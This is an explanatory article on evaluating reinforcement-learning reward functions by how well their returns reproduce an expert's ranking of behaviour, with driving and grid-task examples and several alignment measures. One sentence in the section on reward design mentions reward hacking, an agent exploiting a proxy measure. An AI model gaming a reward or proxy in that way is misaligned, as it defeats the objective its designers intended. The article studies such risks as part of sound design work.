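# Using an expert's ranking of behaviour to choose a reward function

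## Why rank behaviour instead of writing a formula

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. For a board game, it can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. For most practical tasks, somebody has to invent the rule, and there is no correct version to check it against. A ranking can partly fill that gap. A person who knows the task ranks recorded runs of behaviour from best to worst, and an engineer keeps the candidate reward function whose scores come closest to reproducing that order.

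Suppose a firm training the controller of a driverless taxi hires a driving examiner. She can watch two recorded drives and tell which was better, but she has no basis for deciding how many points the controller should earn for a hundred metres of progress or lose for a hard brake. The firm's engineer can write any reward function she asks for and train an agent on it, but he may not know that late braking frightens passengers even when the stop is safe. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes this split as typical of applied work. The domain expert knows the task but usually lacks the training to define a reward function, so she offers preferences, constraints or desired outcomes. The practitioner then has to write or select a reward function that satisfies them.

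A formula for good driving is hard to write because someone must turn each thing that matters into a number and then combine the numbers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight attributes that a driving score should cover, including progress, collisions, fuel, obedience to the law and the passenger's experience. When the researchers tried this for three of the attributes, even progress was difficult. If the score is the fraction of the route completed, a car that always stops exactly halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much prefer the second service for their own commutes. Penalties for breaking the law include fines, lost time and occasionally prison, and there is no obvious way to convert these to a common scale.

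Comparing two whole drives avoids most of this. Knox and colleagues claim only that such a judgement is "sometimes easy", which seems about right. Ranking a smooth arrival above a crash is easy, but ranking two competent drives through different traffic may not be. Ranking also requires less of the expert than demonstrating does. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) point out in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* that a supervisor may recognise correct behaviour in a complex situation without being able to produce it.

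There is some evidence that non-specialists can write rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a robot or a self-driving car doing a small task and asked them to fill in a table of scores that would produce the same behaviour. About 47% of the tables were correct, and about 67% in two follow-up versions of the study, which is better than the literature suggests. But each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened by chance. A table also counted as correct if its best behaviour matched a single video, which is a less demanding test than ranking good, mediocre and bad behaviour correctly. Rani and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

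### Rewards, returns and policies

A trajectory is one recorded run of behaviour: the sequence of states (where the car is, how fast it is going) and actions. The reward function gives a number for each step. The return is the sum of those numbers along the trajectory, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor, written γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

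G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. Training is a search for a policy with the highest possible expected return, meaning the return averaged over everything that might happen.

A reward function for driving might give 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. With γ = 0.9, a car that makes progress for two steps and crashes on the third gets a return of 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09. A car that stays parked for all three steps gets 0, so this reward function ranks the drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. Knox works through a longer version of this calculation in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Of the nine published driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check for this mistake, seven have it.

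Whether raising the crash penalty to 2.2 fixes the problem depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the drive totals −0.2, so the parked car ranks higher. With γ at 0.9, the drive's return is 1 + 0.9 − 1.782, or about 0.12, so the crash ranks higher again. A practitioner who copies a reward function from elsewhere and changes the discount may therefore change the order too.

An expert can rank single trajectories and also trajectory distributions, which are sets of possible trajectories with a probability for each. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a driving policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. If a reward function gives a safe arrival a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, it ranks those three outcomes sensibly. But the policy's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function also ranks the policy above staying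 parked, even though most people would rather not drive than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1, measures how closely a reward function and its discount factor agree with the expert's ranking.

### From what people value to what the agent receives

A driving agent's "objective" may mean what its stakeholders value, an expert's ranking of drives, a task evaluation metric such as miles per collision, or the reward used in training. These can all differ. Each one after the first can be treated as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for the one before it.

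The examiner's ranking may not reflect the values of everyone with a stake in the taxi, partly because she is one person and the stakeholders include passengers, the manufacturer, regulators, pedestrians and the people who live along the road. She may care less about cyclists than the cyclists do. She also ranks only what she sees. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats separately the case where a designer holds the preferences and a different agent does the maximising, and it defines the designer's preferences over histories of what the designer observes. An examiner who watches video does not feel the jolts, so two drives that differ only in comfort may look the same to her. Muslimani and colleagues add that if the stated preferences do not reflect the person's true beliefs, a measure of agreement with them can mislead.

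A metric is a formula for scoring finished behaviour. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires firms to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is any moment when the safety driver takes over or the autonomous mode switches off. Knox and colleagues note that this metric covers only two of their eight attributes and leaves out how hard the driving was and how serious the averted outcome would have been. It can also conflict with miles per collision, because a safety driver who takes over early lowers miles per disengagement but raises miles per collision by preventing crashes. An examiner who watched the drives could tell a cautious safety driver from a poor controller, but neither metric can distinguish them.

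People usually use an existing metric instead of deriving one from a ranking, and they treat it as though it ranked behaviour the way a knowledgeable judge would.

Finally, the designer has to turn the metric into a training reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) divides this work into steps. The designer lists objectives for the task and asks why each matters until the answers stop changing, so that "drive safely, drive smoothly" becomes fewer collisions and less discomfort. The designer then finds a measurable variable for each objective. For collisions, Shi and Knox give the example of peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This proxy can mislead, because an emergency stop that prevents a collision also produces a high peak. Shi and Knox recognise that an agent may exploit a proxy (reward hacking), and they suggest using several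 at once so that satisfying all of them requires something close to the real objective. The designer then chooses weights for the variables, and poor weights can rank behaviours in the wrong order even when the variables are sensible.

Later steps don't correct earlier errors, so a reward function that exactly reproduces a metric or an expert's ranking also reproduces its faults. Selecting a reward function by ranking is attractive because it goes directly from the expert's judgement to the reward, without a metric in between. Many experiments put the metric back in, however. In their user study, Muslimani and colleagues told participants that a domain expert had ranked 12 trajectories, but the order came from the task's evaluation metric. This makes for a clean experiment, but it cannot show what happens when a real expert and the metric disagree.

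### Why the metric does not simply serve as the reward

Sometimes the performance metric can be used as the reward. If the aim is to reach a goal quickly, a reward of −1 per step makes the undiscounted return equal to minus the time taken, so the return measures the same thing as the metric. Hungry-Thirsty, the small test task in that user study, is close to this case. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another, and cannot eat while thirsty. The metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. Muslimani and colleagues used this metric as the reward when they trained the agents that supplied the 12 trajectories.

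Driving is harder because much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes clear only at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions responsible. A single number at the end gives the learning algorithm little information about which of several thousand actions caused it, and current algorithms learn poorly from such sparse rewards. Some metrics, such as a passenger's rating, arrive only after the ride. Miles per collision is a rate over many drives, so it has no useful value for one uneventful trip.

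So practitioners write dense rewards, which give feedback at every step and tend to contain hints about how to drive. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 clearly included such hints, a practice called reward shaping. The hints included bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. Either can be wrong, as when a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably at the kerb and the car ought to move over. In one racing task, the cars failed to find the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track, as its designers acknowledged. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but Knox and colleagues found no discussion of such a guarantee for any of the eight shaped rewards they examined most closely. The training reward therefore differs from the metric on purpose, and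 the practitioner needs a way to check whether it still ranks behaviour correctly.

### Training an agent on every candidate

Practitioners usually design reward functions by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, then change the function and train again. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Knox also reports that, in a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way.

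Tuning a reward function by training agents is slow. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners to set the reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down between two flags. To evaluate one reward function, the researchers trained agents from five random starting points and ran 125 test landings. Participants who worked without the coefficient changed their weights 50 times on average. Testing every version to that standard would have taken 250 training runs per person, so participants saw returns on recorded trajectories instead of newly trained agents. For the tiny Hungry-Thirsty grid, the earlier study used three learning algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, or 540 runs for each reward function. Few practitioners would be so thorough, and a reward function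 tested with one algorithm may suit only that algorithm. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train their final agent for longer than the ones they tuned on, which puts the reward function in conditions where nobody has tested it. Ratner and colleagues describe a related frustration in robotics, where a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment breaks it in another.

A practitioner can check a candidate reward function against a ranking without training an agent. He adds up the rewards it assigns along each recorded trajectory, then compares the resulting order with the expert's. Most of the work is the expert's ranking, and Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that their timings exclude it. But the expert ranks the trajectories only once, and the practitioner can then test any number of candidates.

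It is plausible but unproven that a reward function that orders old trajectories well will also train a good agent. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested this with a pool of 400 preferences and found that a reward function's agreement with the preferences reliably predicted which agents the judge would prefer only when the set of preferences was large enough. The paper's own design runs gathered ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, and it concludes that checking agreement probably did little to help them.

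### Choosing, tuning and learning

Selection by ranking, in the strict sense, means choosing among reward functions that somebody has already written. In the Hungry-Thirsty study participants saw two at a time and picked one. Tuning starts from a written list of features and leaves the weights open. The Lunar Lander participants had eight to set, and were free to propose any combination, guided by the choices of a domain expert who had watched 148 pairs of video clips and marked the better landing in each. (The expert was one of the researchers.)

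Learning a reward model takes the writing away as well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out an influential version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where a person compares short segments of behaviour and the agent never receives a reward from the environment. The standard method assumes that people tend to pick the trajectory with the higher total reward, with probability

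P(A over B) = exp(G_A) / (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B)),

where G is here the undiscounted total. If a model scores the three-step crash at 1 and the parked car at 0, it predicts that people will choose the crash 73% of the time. Each recorded choice of the parked car counts against that prediction, and training adjusts the model until such choices become more probable. The method of Shi and Knox sits between tuning and learning: the features are written down, and the answers to a series of comparisons, each designed to rule out about half of the remaining possibilities, settle the weights.

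Studies of tuning and learning reward functions are relevant to choosing one because they also compare returns with a person's judgements, but they define success differently. *ICPL* (2024), a paper on learning from preferences with the help of language models, defines the problem as finding the reward function whose trained policy best complies with the preferences. A reward function can meet that standard even if it misorders many trajectories that the trained agent never produces. It can also fail the standard despite ordering the recorded trajectories perfectly, if the learning algorithm cannot train a good policy with it.

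A learned model can fit more complicated preferences than a practitioner could write down, but he can't read it the way he can read a list of eight weights. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward function without already knowing the true objective, and they consider it unacceptable to trust one blindly for driving. They recommend giving it the same partial tests as a handwritten reward function, such as comparing its ranking of behaviour with people's.

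## How agreement with a ranking is measured

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares the expert's ranking with the order of the returns. It adapts Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 that measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* proposed the coefficient and used it to look for misalignment in human-designed reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2025 and proved when the score stays the same.

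### Counting the pairs

The expert first says, for each pair of items (trajectories or trajectory distributions), which is better or that they are equally good. A full ranking of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 12 trajectories in the Hungry-Thirsty study give 66 pairs.

Muslimani and colleagues assume that the expert's preferences are transitive, meaning that if she puts A above B and B above C, she also puts A above C. If she instead put C above A, a reward function could match her on at most two of the three pairs.

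The practitioner then computes the return of each item in the same pairs, using the expected return where an item is a distribution. The item with the higher return ranks higher, regardless of the size of the gap.

He can now sort the pairs and count them:

- P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order.
- Q is the number that they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number that tie only under the reward function: the returns are equal, but the expert has a preference.
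- Y₀ is the number that tie only for the expert.

Pairs that tie in both rankings drop out. The coefficient is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

The first bracket under the root counts the pairs on which the expert has a preference, and the second counts the pairs on which the returns differ. Dividing by the root keeps the score between −1, where the reward function reverses every preference, and 1, where it reproduces them all.

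The driving example from Muslimani and colleagues has four items: a safe arrival, a parked car, a crash and the 90/10 gamble between arriving and crashing. An expert who would rather stay parked than take the gamble makes these six comparisons:

| Pair | Expert's choice | Returns | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, parked | Arrival | 10, 0 | Yes |
| Arrival, gamble | Arrival | 10, 4 | Yes |
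| Arrival, crash | Arrival | 10, −50 | Yes |
| Parked, gamble | Parked | 0, 4 | No |
| Parked, crash | Parked | 0, −50 | Yes |
| Gamble, crash | Gamble | 4, −50 | Yes |

So P is 5, Q is 1 and there are no ties. The score is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6) = 4/6, or about 0.67.

If there are no ties, the score is twice the share of matching pairs, minus 1. A score of 0.67 means that 83% of the pairs match, and a score of 0 means that half do, which is what guessing would achieve. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper on predicting rewards from camera images, interprets Kendall's tau the same way, so 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs it counts are in the right order.

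The score gives every pair the same weight, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose another reward function gives a parked car 10, a safe arrival 5 and a crash −50. The gamble's expected return is then 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 = −0.5. This function also gets one pair wrong, so it also scores 0.67. But it puts the parked car above the safe arrival, so an agent trained on it would learn to stay parked. The original function at least ranks a safe arrival first. The scores alone don't distinguish these faults, so a practitioner should also check which pairs are in the wrong order.

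### Ties and constant rewards

Suppose the examiner compares five drives, which makes ten pairs, and has a preference in each. A reward function matches her on seven pairs, reverses one and gives equal returns in the other two. Then P = 7, Q = 1, X₀ = 2 and Y₀ = 0, and the score is

(7 − 1)/√(10 × 8) = 6/√80 ≈ 0.67.

Breaking both ties with small changes to the reward function would raise the score to 0.8 if both pairs then matched the expert's ranking, or lower it to 0.4 if both reversed it. The midpoint is 0.6, so a tie scores slightly higher than breaking it at random would on average. A reward function that ties where the expert has a preference can never score 1. For example, one with eight matches, two ties and no reversals scores 0.89.

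The expert's ranking can contain ties too. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, two of the trajectories had the same metric score of 56.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses a simpler variant, tau-a, which subtracts the share of reversed pairs from the share of matching ones. It also replaces the return with the average reward per step, because its clips vary in length and racing has no natural end. A short clip with a high average reward therefore outranks a longer one with a lower average, even if the longer clip has the larger total.

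If a reward function gives every item the same return, the coefficient is undefined because its formula becomes 0/0. Every pair is tied under the reward function, so P and Q are both 0. No pair is tied only in the expert's ranking, so Y₀ is also 0.

A constant reward per step gives equal returns only if all the trajectories are equally long. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a coefficient of −1 for a constant reward on a small navigation task. The paper doesn't explain this result, but the cause is probably episode length. The preferred trajectories came from an agent that reliably reached the goal, which ends the episode, while the rejected ones came from a less trained agent that presumably took longer. A positive constant would then have given the rejected trajectory the higher return every time.

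### Changes that leave the score alone

Two reward functions can look quite different and still rank behaviour identically. A useful measure should give them the same score. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under two common changes to a reward function, provided that trajectories never end.

The simpler change is to multiply every reward by a positive number a and add a constant b. Each return G then becomes

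G′ = aG + b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = aG + b/(1 − γ).

Adding the same number to every item's value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, keeps each pair in the same order and leaves ties as ties, so the counts in the formula don't change.

When episodes differ in length, the added constant can change their ranking. With γ = 0.9, a car that arrives on its second step, earning 0 and then 1, has a return of 0.9. A car that wanders for ten steps and earns nothing has a return of 0. If the practitioner adds 1 to every step's reward, the first car's return rises to 2.8 and the second's to about 6.5, so the wandering car ranks higher. Hungry-Thirsty avoids this problem because every episode stops after 200 steps.

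The other change is potential-based shaping, a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might rise as the car approaches its destination. The new reward for moving from s to s′ is

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The car earns a bonus for reaching a promising state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory that starts at s₀, the shaping adds

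[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and so on down the line. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, so

G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

Shaping does not change the order of two trajectories that start in the same state, because it lowers both returns by the same amount. For trajectory distributions, that amount is the average potential of the start state, so the distributions being compared must have the same probability of starting in each state for shaping to preserve their order.

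The guarantee fails without a shared start. Suppose one drive begins at the depot and has a return of 5, while another begins halfway along the route and has a return of 4. If a designer sets the potential to 3 at the depot and 0 at the halfway point, the first return falls to 2 and the second stays at 4. This reverses their order, even though the shaping gives the agent no new reason to drive differently. Muslimani and colleagues show that whenever the start distributions differ, some potential will reverse the order. The designer can do this by giving a large enough potential to the states where the higher-ranked item is more likely to begin.

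For this reason, they fixed the agent's start square and the positions of the food and water when they generated trajectories for their user study. An examiner ranking simulated taxi drives could do the same. This would be much harder with recordings from real roads, since few drives begin in the same traffic. The practitioner can still compute a score from such recordings, but it may change if somebody adds a harmless shaping term.

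The cancellation is also incomplete when an episode stops early. After T steps, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, which depends on the final state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 200 steps, as in Hungry-Thirsty, this term is about 13% of the final state's potential. That could reverse the order of a pair whose returns are close, but probably not one whose returns are far apart.

### Which behaviours to rank

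The expert can give a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs uncompared, and the formula then counts only the pairs she judged. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, she puts the first and second of three items above the third but doesn't compare those two with each other. The reward function puts the first above the third and the third above the second. One pair matches and one doesn't, so the score is 0. If she also compared the first and second, the score would become 0.33 or −0.33, depending on which she preferred.

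Partial rankings are useful where some comparisons make little sense. For their 2026 experiments in the Gran Turismo racing game, Muslimani and colleagues collected 79 races and asked experts to rank them from most aggressive to most timid, but only within small groups that used the same car and the same kind of opponent. This produced 118 pairs, while a full ranking would have contained 3,081.

The choice of behaviour matters as well as the number of pairs. If every recorded drive follows an empty motorway, a reward function can score 1 and still be badly wrong about pedestrians. Muslimani and colleagues advise ranking trajectories that differ in kind, and suggest taking them from partly trained agents, human demonstrations or programs trained to imitate people. For Hungry-Thirsty, they sorted partly trained agents' runs into low, medium and high scores on the metric and drew four from each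 group. In that small task, scores from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200. Sorting by overall success may still miss some kinds of behaviour, because two drives can be equally bad for different reasons and the sample may include only one of them.

An expert's time is limited, so it also helps to ask about the pairs whose comparison would be most informative. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for reward functions that a program learns from a person's choices. The program assigns a probability to each possible set of weights and updates it after every answer. The established approach asks the question expected to reveal the most about the exact weights. Ellis and colleagues argue that this wastes questions, because many sets of weights rank behaviour identically. A weight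 on reversing, for example, might affect only a handful of drives.

Ellis and colleagues' method asks the expert the question whose answer should bring the remaining plausible reward functions into closest agreement. The designer chooses how to measure agreement. One option is to compare how two reward functions rank a set of trajectories. Once all the plausible functions rank those trajectories the same way, further questions gain nothing. The trajectories should resemble those the agent will encounter in use, even if the expert judges clips from a simulator. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over the established approach in learning rewards that carried over to new settings.

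### A version that an algorithm can train on

The coefficient works for choosing between reward functions, but it is awkward for learning one. Learning algorithms usually make small changes to the weights in whatever direction improves the score. Most small changes leave every pair in the same order, so the coefficient stays the same and doesn't show which direction would improve it.

In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues introduce Soft-TAC, which replaces the count with a smooth curve:

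Soft-TAC = the average over all pairs of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories. The label y is 1 if the expert prefers the first and −1 if she prefers the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0 and levels off at 1 and −1, and α sets how steep it is. Training minimises 1 − Soft-TAC.

As α grows, each matching pair contributes 1 to the average and each reversed pair contributes −1, so Soft-TAC approaches the coefficient. The proof covers only pairs without ties. In the earlier case with ten pairs, two of which tied under the reward function, Soft-TAC would approach 0.6, while the coefficient is 0.67. If every pair tied, Soft-TAC would be 0 and the coefficient would be undefined.

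Muslimani and colleagues set α to 1 in their experiments. At that setting, Soft-TAC depends on the size of the rewards, unlike the coefficient. In the driving example, both are 0.67. Dividing every reward by 100 keeps the returns in the same order, so the coefficient doesn't change, but Soft-TAC falls to 0.27. An algorithm can therefore improve its Soft-TAC by scaling up all the weights together, without correcting any pair. The researchers kept the weights of their linear models within fixed bounds (−200 to 200 in Lunar Lander), which limits this effect.

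Cross-entropy, the loss in the standard method of learning from preferences, is also sensitive to scale. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The two losses differ mainly on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. Suppose the model gives the expert's preferred trajectory a return 5 points lower than the other one. Under cross-entropy, the gradient (how strongly the pair pushes the returns apart or together) is about 0.99 in size, close to its maximum of 1. Under Soft-TAC with α = 1, it is about 0.0002, because the curve is almost flat at that difference.

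This helps when the label is a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues show this with five items whose features are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reward is the feature times a single weight, and higher features are better. The training data contain four correct comparisons between neighbours and one mislabelled pair that ranks the item with feature 2 above the item with feature 4.

With Soft-TAC, the weight rose steadily to about 2.3, and by the end of training the mislabelled pair's gradient had shrunk to about 0.0006, against about 0.035 for each correct pair. With cross-entropy, the mislabelled pair kept a gradient of about 1.5, while each of the four correct pairs had a gradient of 0.3 to 0.4 in the opposite direction. Together, the four roughly cancelled the mislabelled pair's gradient, so the weight stalled. Solving the formula for this balance gives a weight a little above 0.5.

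Both weights in the example are positive, so they rank the five items identically, and each would have a coefficient of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 on these five pairs. The size of a weight affects the ranking only when the reward has other parts, as it did in one of the Gran Turismo experiments. There, the algorithm learned the weight on progress along the track while the other weights stayed fixed. The learned weight was 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with cross-entropy.

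The same flat curve can also cause training to nearly ignore a correct comparison. Suppose only one of the examiner's comparisons involves a cyclist, and she is right about it, but the model strongly favours the other drive. Soft-TAC gives that comparison almost no influence, just as it would if she had pressed the wrong button. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, mistaken labels do not change which reward function is best, but the proof does not help an algorithm detect a rare, correct label. Anyone who trains with Soft-TAC should check the pairs that the finished model still ranks differently from the expert.

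### Other measures and what they need

Several other methods can evaluate a reward function without training an agent on it. They differ mainly in what the practitioner must already have.

| Measure | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Preferences between recorded behaviours | A score from −1 to 1 |
| EPIC, DARD and STARC | A reference reward | A distance from that reward |
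| Knox and MacGlashan's test | A person's preferences | Misaligned or not |
| Value alignment verification | A reference reward | Aligned or not |
| PPAC | Preferred and rejected trajectories, and a way to run new policies | A score from −1 to 1 |

EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, converts two reward functions to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping. It then measures how well their values correlate over a fixed collection of transitions, or single steps from one state to the next. DARD (2022) compares them only on transitions that are possible in the environment, so it needs a model of how the environment behaves. STARC (2024) places both methods in a more general framework with stronger theoretical guarantees.

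All three require a reference reward, so they suit a benchmark whose designers have supplied one. They are little use to the taxi firm, because if its engineer had the correct reward function, he would train the agent on it. Ellis and colleagues avoid this problem by using EPIC to compare plausible reward functions with each other, which doesn't require any of them to be the true one.

The coefficient can also measure agreement with a ranking from a reference reward instead of an expert. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses it this way to compare five learning methods on three simulated control tasks, with scores from −0.01 to 0.88. The trajectories came from training, so these scores partly depend on what the agents did during training. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) argues for using the coefficient rather than testing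 trained agents, partly because it requires fewer resources. Another reason is that an agent's performance only provides information about the behaviour that the reward function ranks highest, while the coefficient also covers the rest of the ranking.

Checking rewards one state at a time would take even less work, but it can mislead. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several objectives from preferences, notes that a model can order individual states well and still put whole behaviours in the wrong order. On a simulated hopping robot, one method had the higher coefficient even though it matched individual states much less well.

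Knox and MacGlashan's 2024 test needs no reference reward. It checks for preferences that a reward function contradicts, and a single contradiction shows that the function is misaligned. Value alignment verification checks whether an agent's behaviour is optimal. Both give only a yes or a no, which is enough for a final check but not for tuning, because a practitioner who raised a reward function's coefficient from 0.3 to 0.6 would still get a "no". Muslimani and colleagues also object to judging a reward function by its optimal behaviour alone, because the ranking of suboptimal behaviour matters if the agent is working while it learns.

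Wang and colleagues accept the case for using preferences but consider the coefficient too coarse. They propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which uses a longer ranking built from simple pairs. The method starts with trajectories that somebody preferred and others that they rejected. From the preferred trajectories, a program estimates the return the expert could expect after taking each action in each state. It also trains a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories, then improves that policy in small steps by raising the probability of actions that the estimate favours. In theory, each step produces a better policy than the last, so the program can rank the policies without asking the expert more questions. It then runs the policies, computes their returns under the candidate reward function and correlates the order of those returns with the order in which the policies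 were produced.

Wang and colleagues tested both measures on the navigation task with five reward functions: the true one, a shaped version, one with a small bonus for an unrelated goal, one with a large bonus for that goal, and a constant. Their PPAC scores were 0.98, 0.98, 0.64, 0.48 and −0.94, respectively. On the coefficient, the first four all scored a perfect 1. The pattern was similar for a simulated running robot, where the researchers also tried STARC. STARC placed the shaped version further from the true reward than the version with the small bonus, although shaping should have made no difference.

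The comparison shows that a varied ranking detects more than a narrow one, but not that PPAC's formula is better than the coefficient's, because the two were computed from different data. The coefficient was computed only from pairs in which one trajectory came from a fully trained agent and the other from a half-trained one. All four reward functions put those pairs in the right order, so 1 was the correct coefficient for each. Muslimani and colleagues specifically recommend a wider range of behaviour than that. PPAC was computed from a ranking that included intermediate policies, and Wang and colleagues did not report the coefficient for the same policies.

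Unlike the coefficient, PPAC also assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from a single expert who behaves optimally under the true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from a single worse policy. A ranking of 12 drives doesn't fit this assumption, because a drive in the middle is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. The practitioner also needs a simulator or some other safe way to run deliberately mediocre policies, whereas the coefficient needs only recordings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that with too few comparisons the estimate behind the chain becomes unreliable, and the policies may then not improve in the order PPAC assumes.

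## What a ranking leaves undetermined

Suppose the examiner ranks a safe arrival above a parked car, and a parked car above a crash. One candidate reward function gives these outcomes returns of 10, 0 and −50, and another gives them 10, 0 and −1000. Both reproduce her ranking, so both have a coefficient of 1. But they lead to different choices when an agent can either stay parked or take a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. With a crash at −50, the gamble's expected return is 4, so the agent would take it. With a crash at −1000, the expected return is −91, so the agent would stay parked. The choice changes at a crash return of −90, where the gamble's expected return is 0, the same as staying parked.

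### Order and size

Even unlimited, error-free comparisons of single outcomes can fail to show what an agent should do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with an agent that must choose between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing is worth −10. The agent should take the risk if winning is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person who compares the outcomes ranks winning first, safety second and losing last, so the comparisons cannot distinguish one case from the other.

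Occasional mistakes would help show how large the gap in returns is, because they become rarer as the gap grows. Under the standard model of choice, a person would pick safety over a win worth 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a win worth 11 about once in 60,000. Telling these two cases apart would take more comparisons of a single pair than anyone is going to collect.

The practical solution is to include gambles in the ranking. If the examiner would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, the crash return must be below −90 (with the other two returns fixed at 10 and 0). If she would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance, it must be above −9,990. A few more questions would narrow the range. In their review of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues recommend a similar check, which is to find the odds at which a gamble and a sure outcome have equal value under a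 reward function, then compare those odds with the risk that people consider acceptable. Even with a crash return of −1,000, driving is better than staying parked at any crash rate below about one trip in 100.

The coefficient can take rankings of gambles as input, but Muslimani and colleagues used rankings of single trajectories in both of their user studies. A high score in those studies therefore gives little evidence of how a reward function handles risk.

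### When preferences between gambles fit a reward

A ranking of gambles determines the returns only if the expert's preferences are consistent in certain ways. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions in the 1940s. There are four:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
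- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third outcome.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

If her preferences meet all four axioms, each outcome can be given a number such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Continuity means that at some probability of a crash she is indifferent between the gamble and staying parked, and that probability determines how bad the crash is. If it is 2%, the crash is worth −490 on the scale used here.

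These numbers belong to whole drives, whereas a reinforcement learning agent needs a reward at each step. A designer could define a step's reward as the change it makes to the value of the drive so far, but that change may depend on everything that has already happened. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* therefore adds a fifth condition. Take two possible drives and put the same step, t, in front of both. The strength of the preference between them must change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. The paper proves that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward r and discount γ satisfy

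u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where u is the value of a drive and h is the rest of it. This discount can vary from step to step. Most reinforcement learning uses a single constant, so it cannot represent every set of preferences that the theorem covers.

An examiner could easily violate the fifth condition. Suppose she tolerates one hard brake but not two. She may prefer a quick drive with one hard brake to a slow drive with none, but reverse that preference if both drives begin with an extra hard brake. A reward that depends only on the current step cannot express this. The engineer can fix this by adding a count of earlier hard brakes to the state.

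Hard limits are more awkward because they break independence. Suppose a regulator allows at most 1% of trips to end in a crash. Policy A takes 30 minutes and never crashes, while policy B takes 20 minutes and crashes on 2% of trips. The regulator prefers A, because B breaks the rule. Now suppose half of all trips will use A, and the regulator must choose a policy for the rest. The regulator now prefers B, because it saves time and the overall crash rate is 1%, which is allowed. No reward function can reproduce both choices through expected return. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a similar example with two actions and four possible histories.

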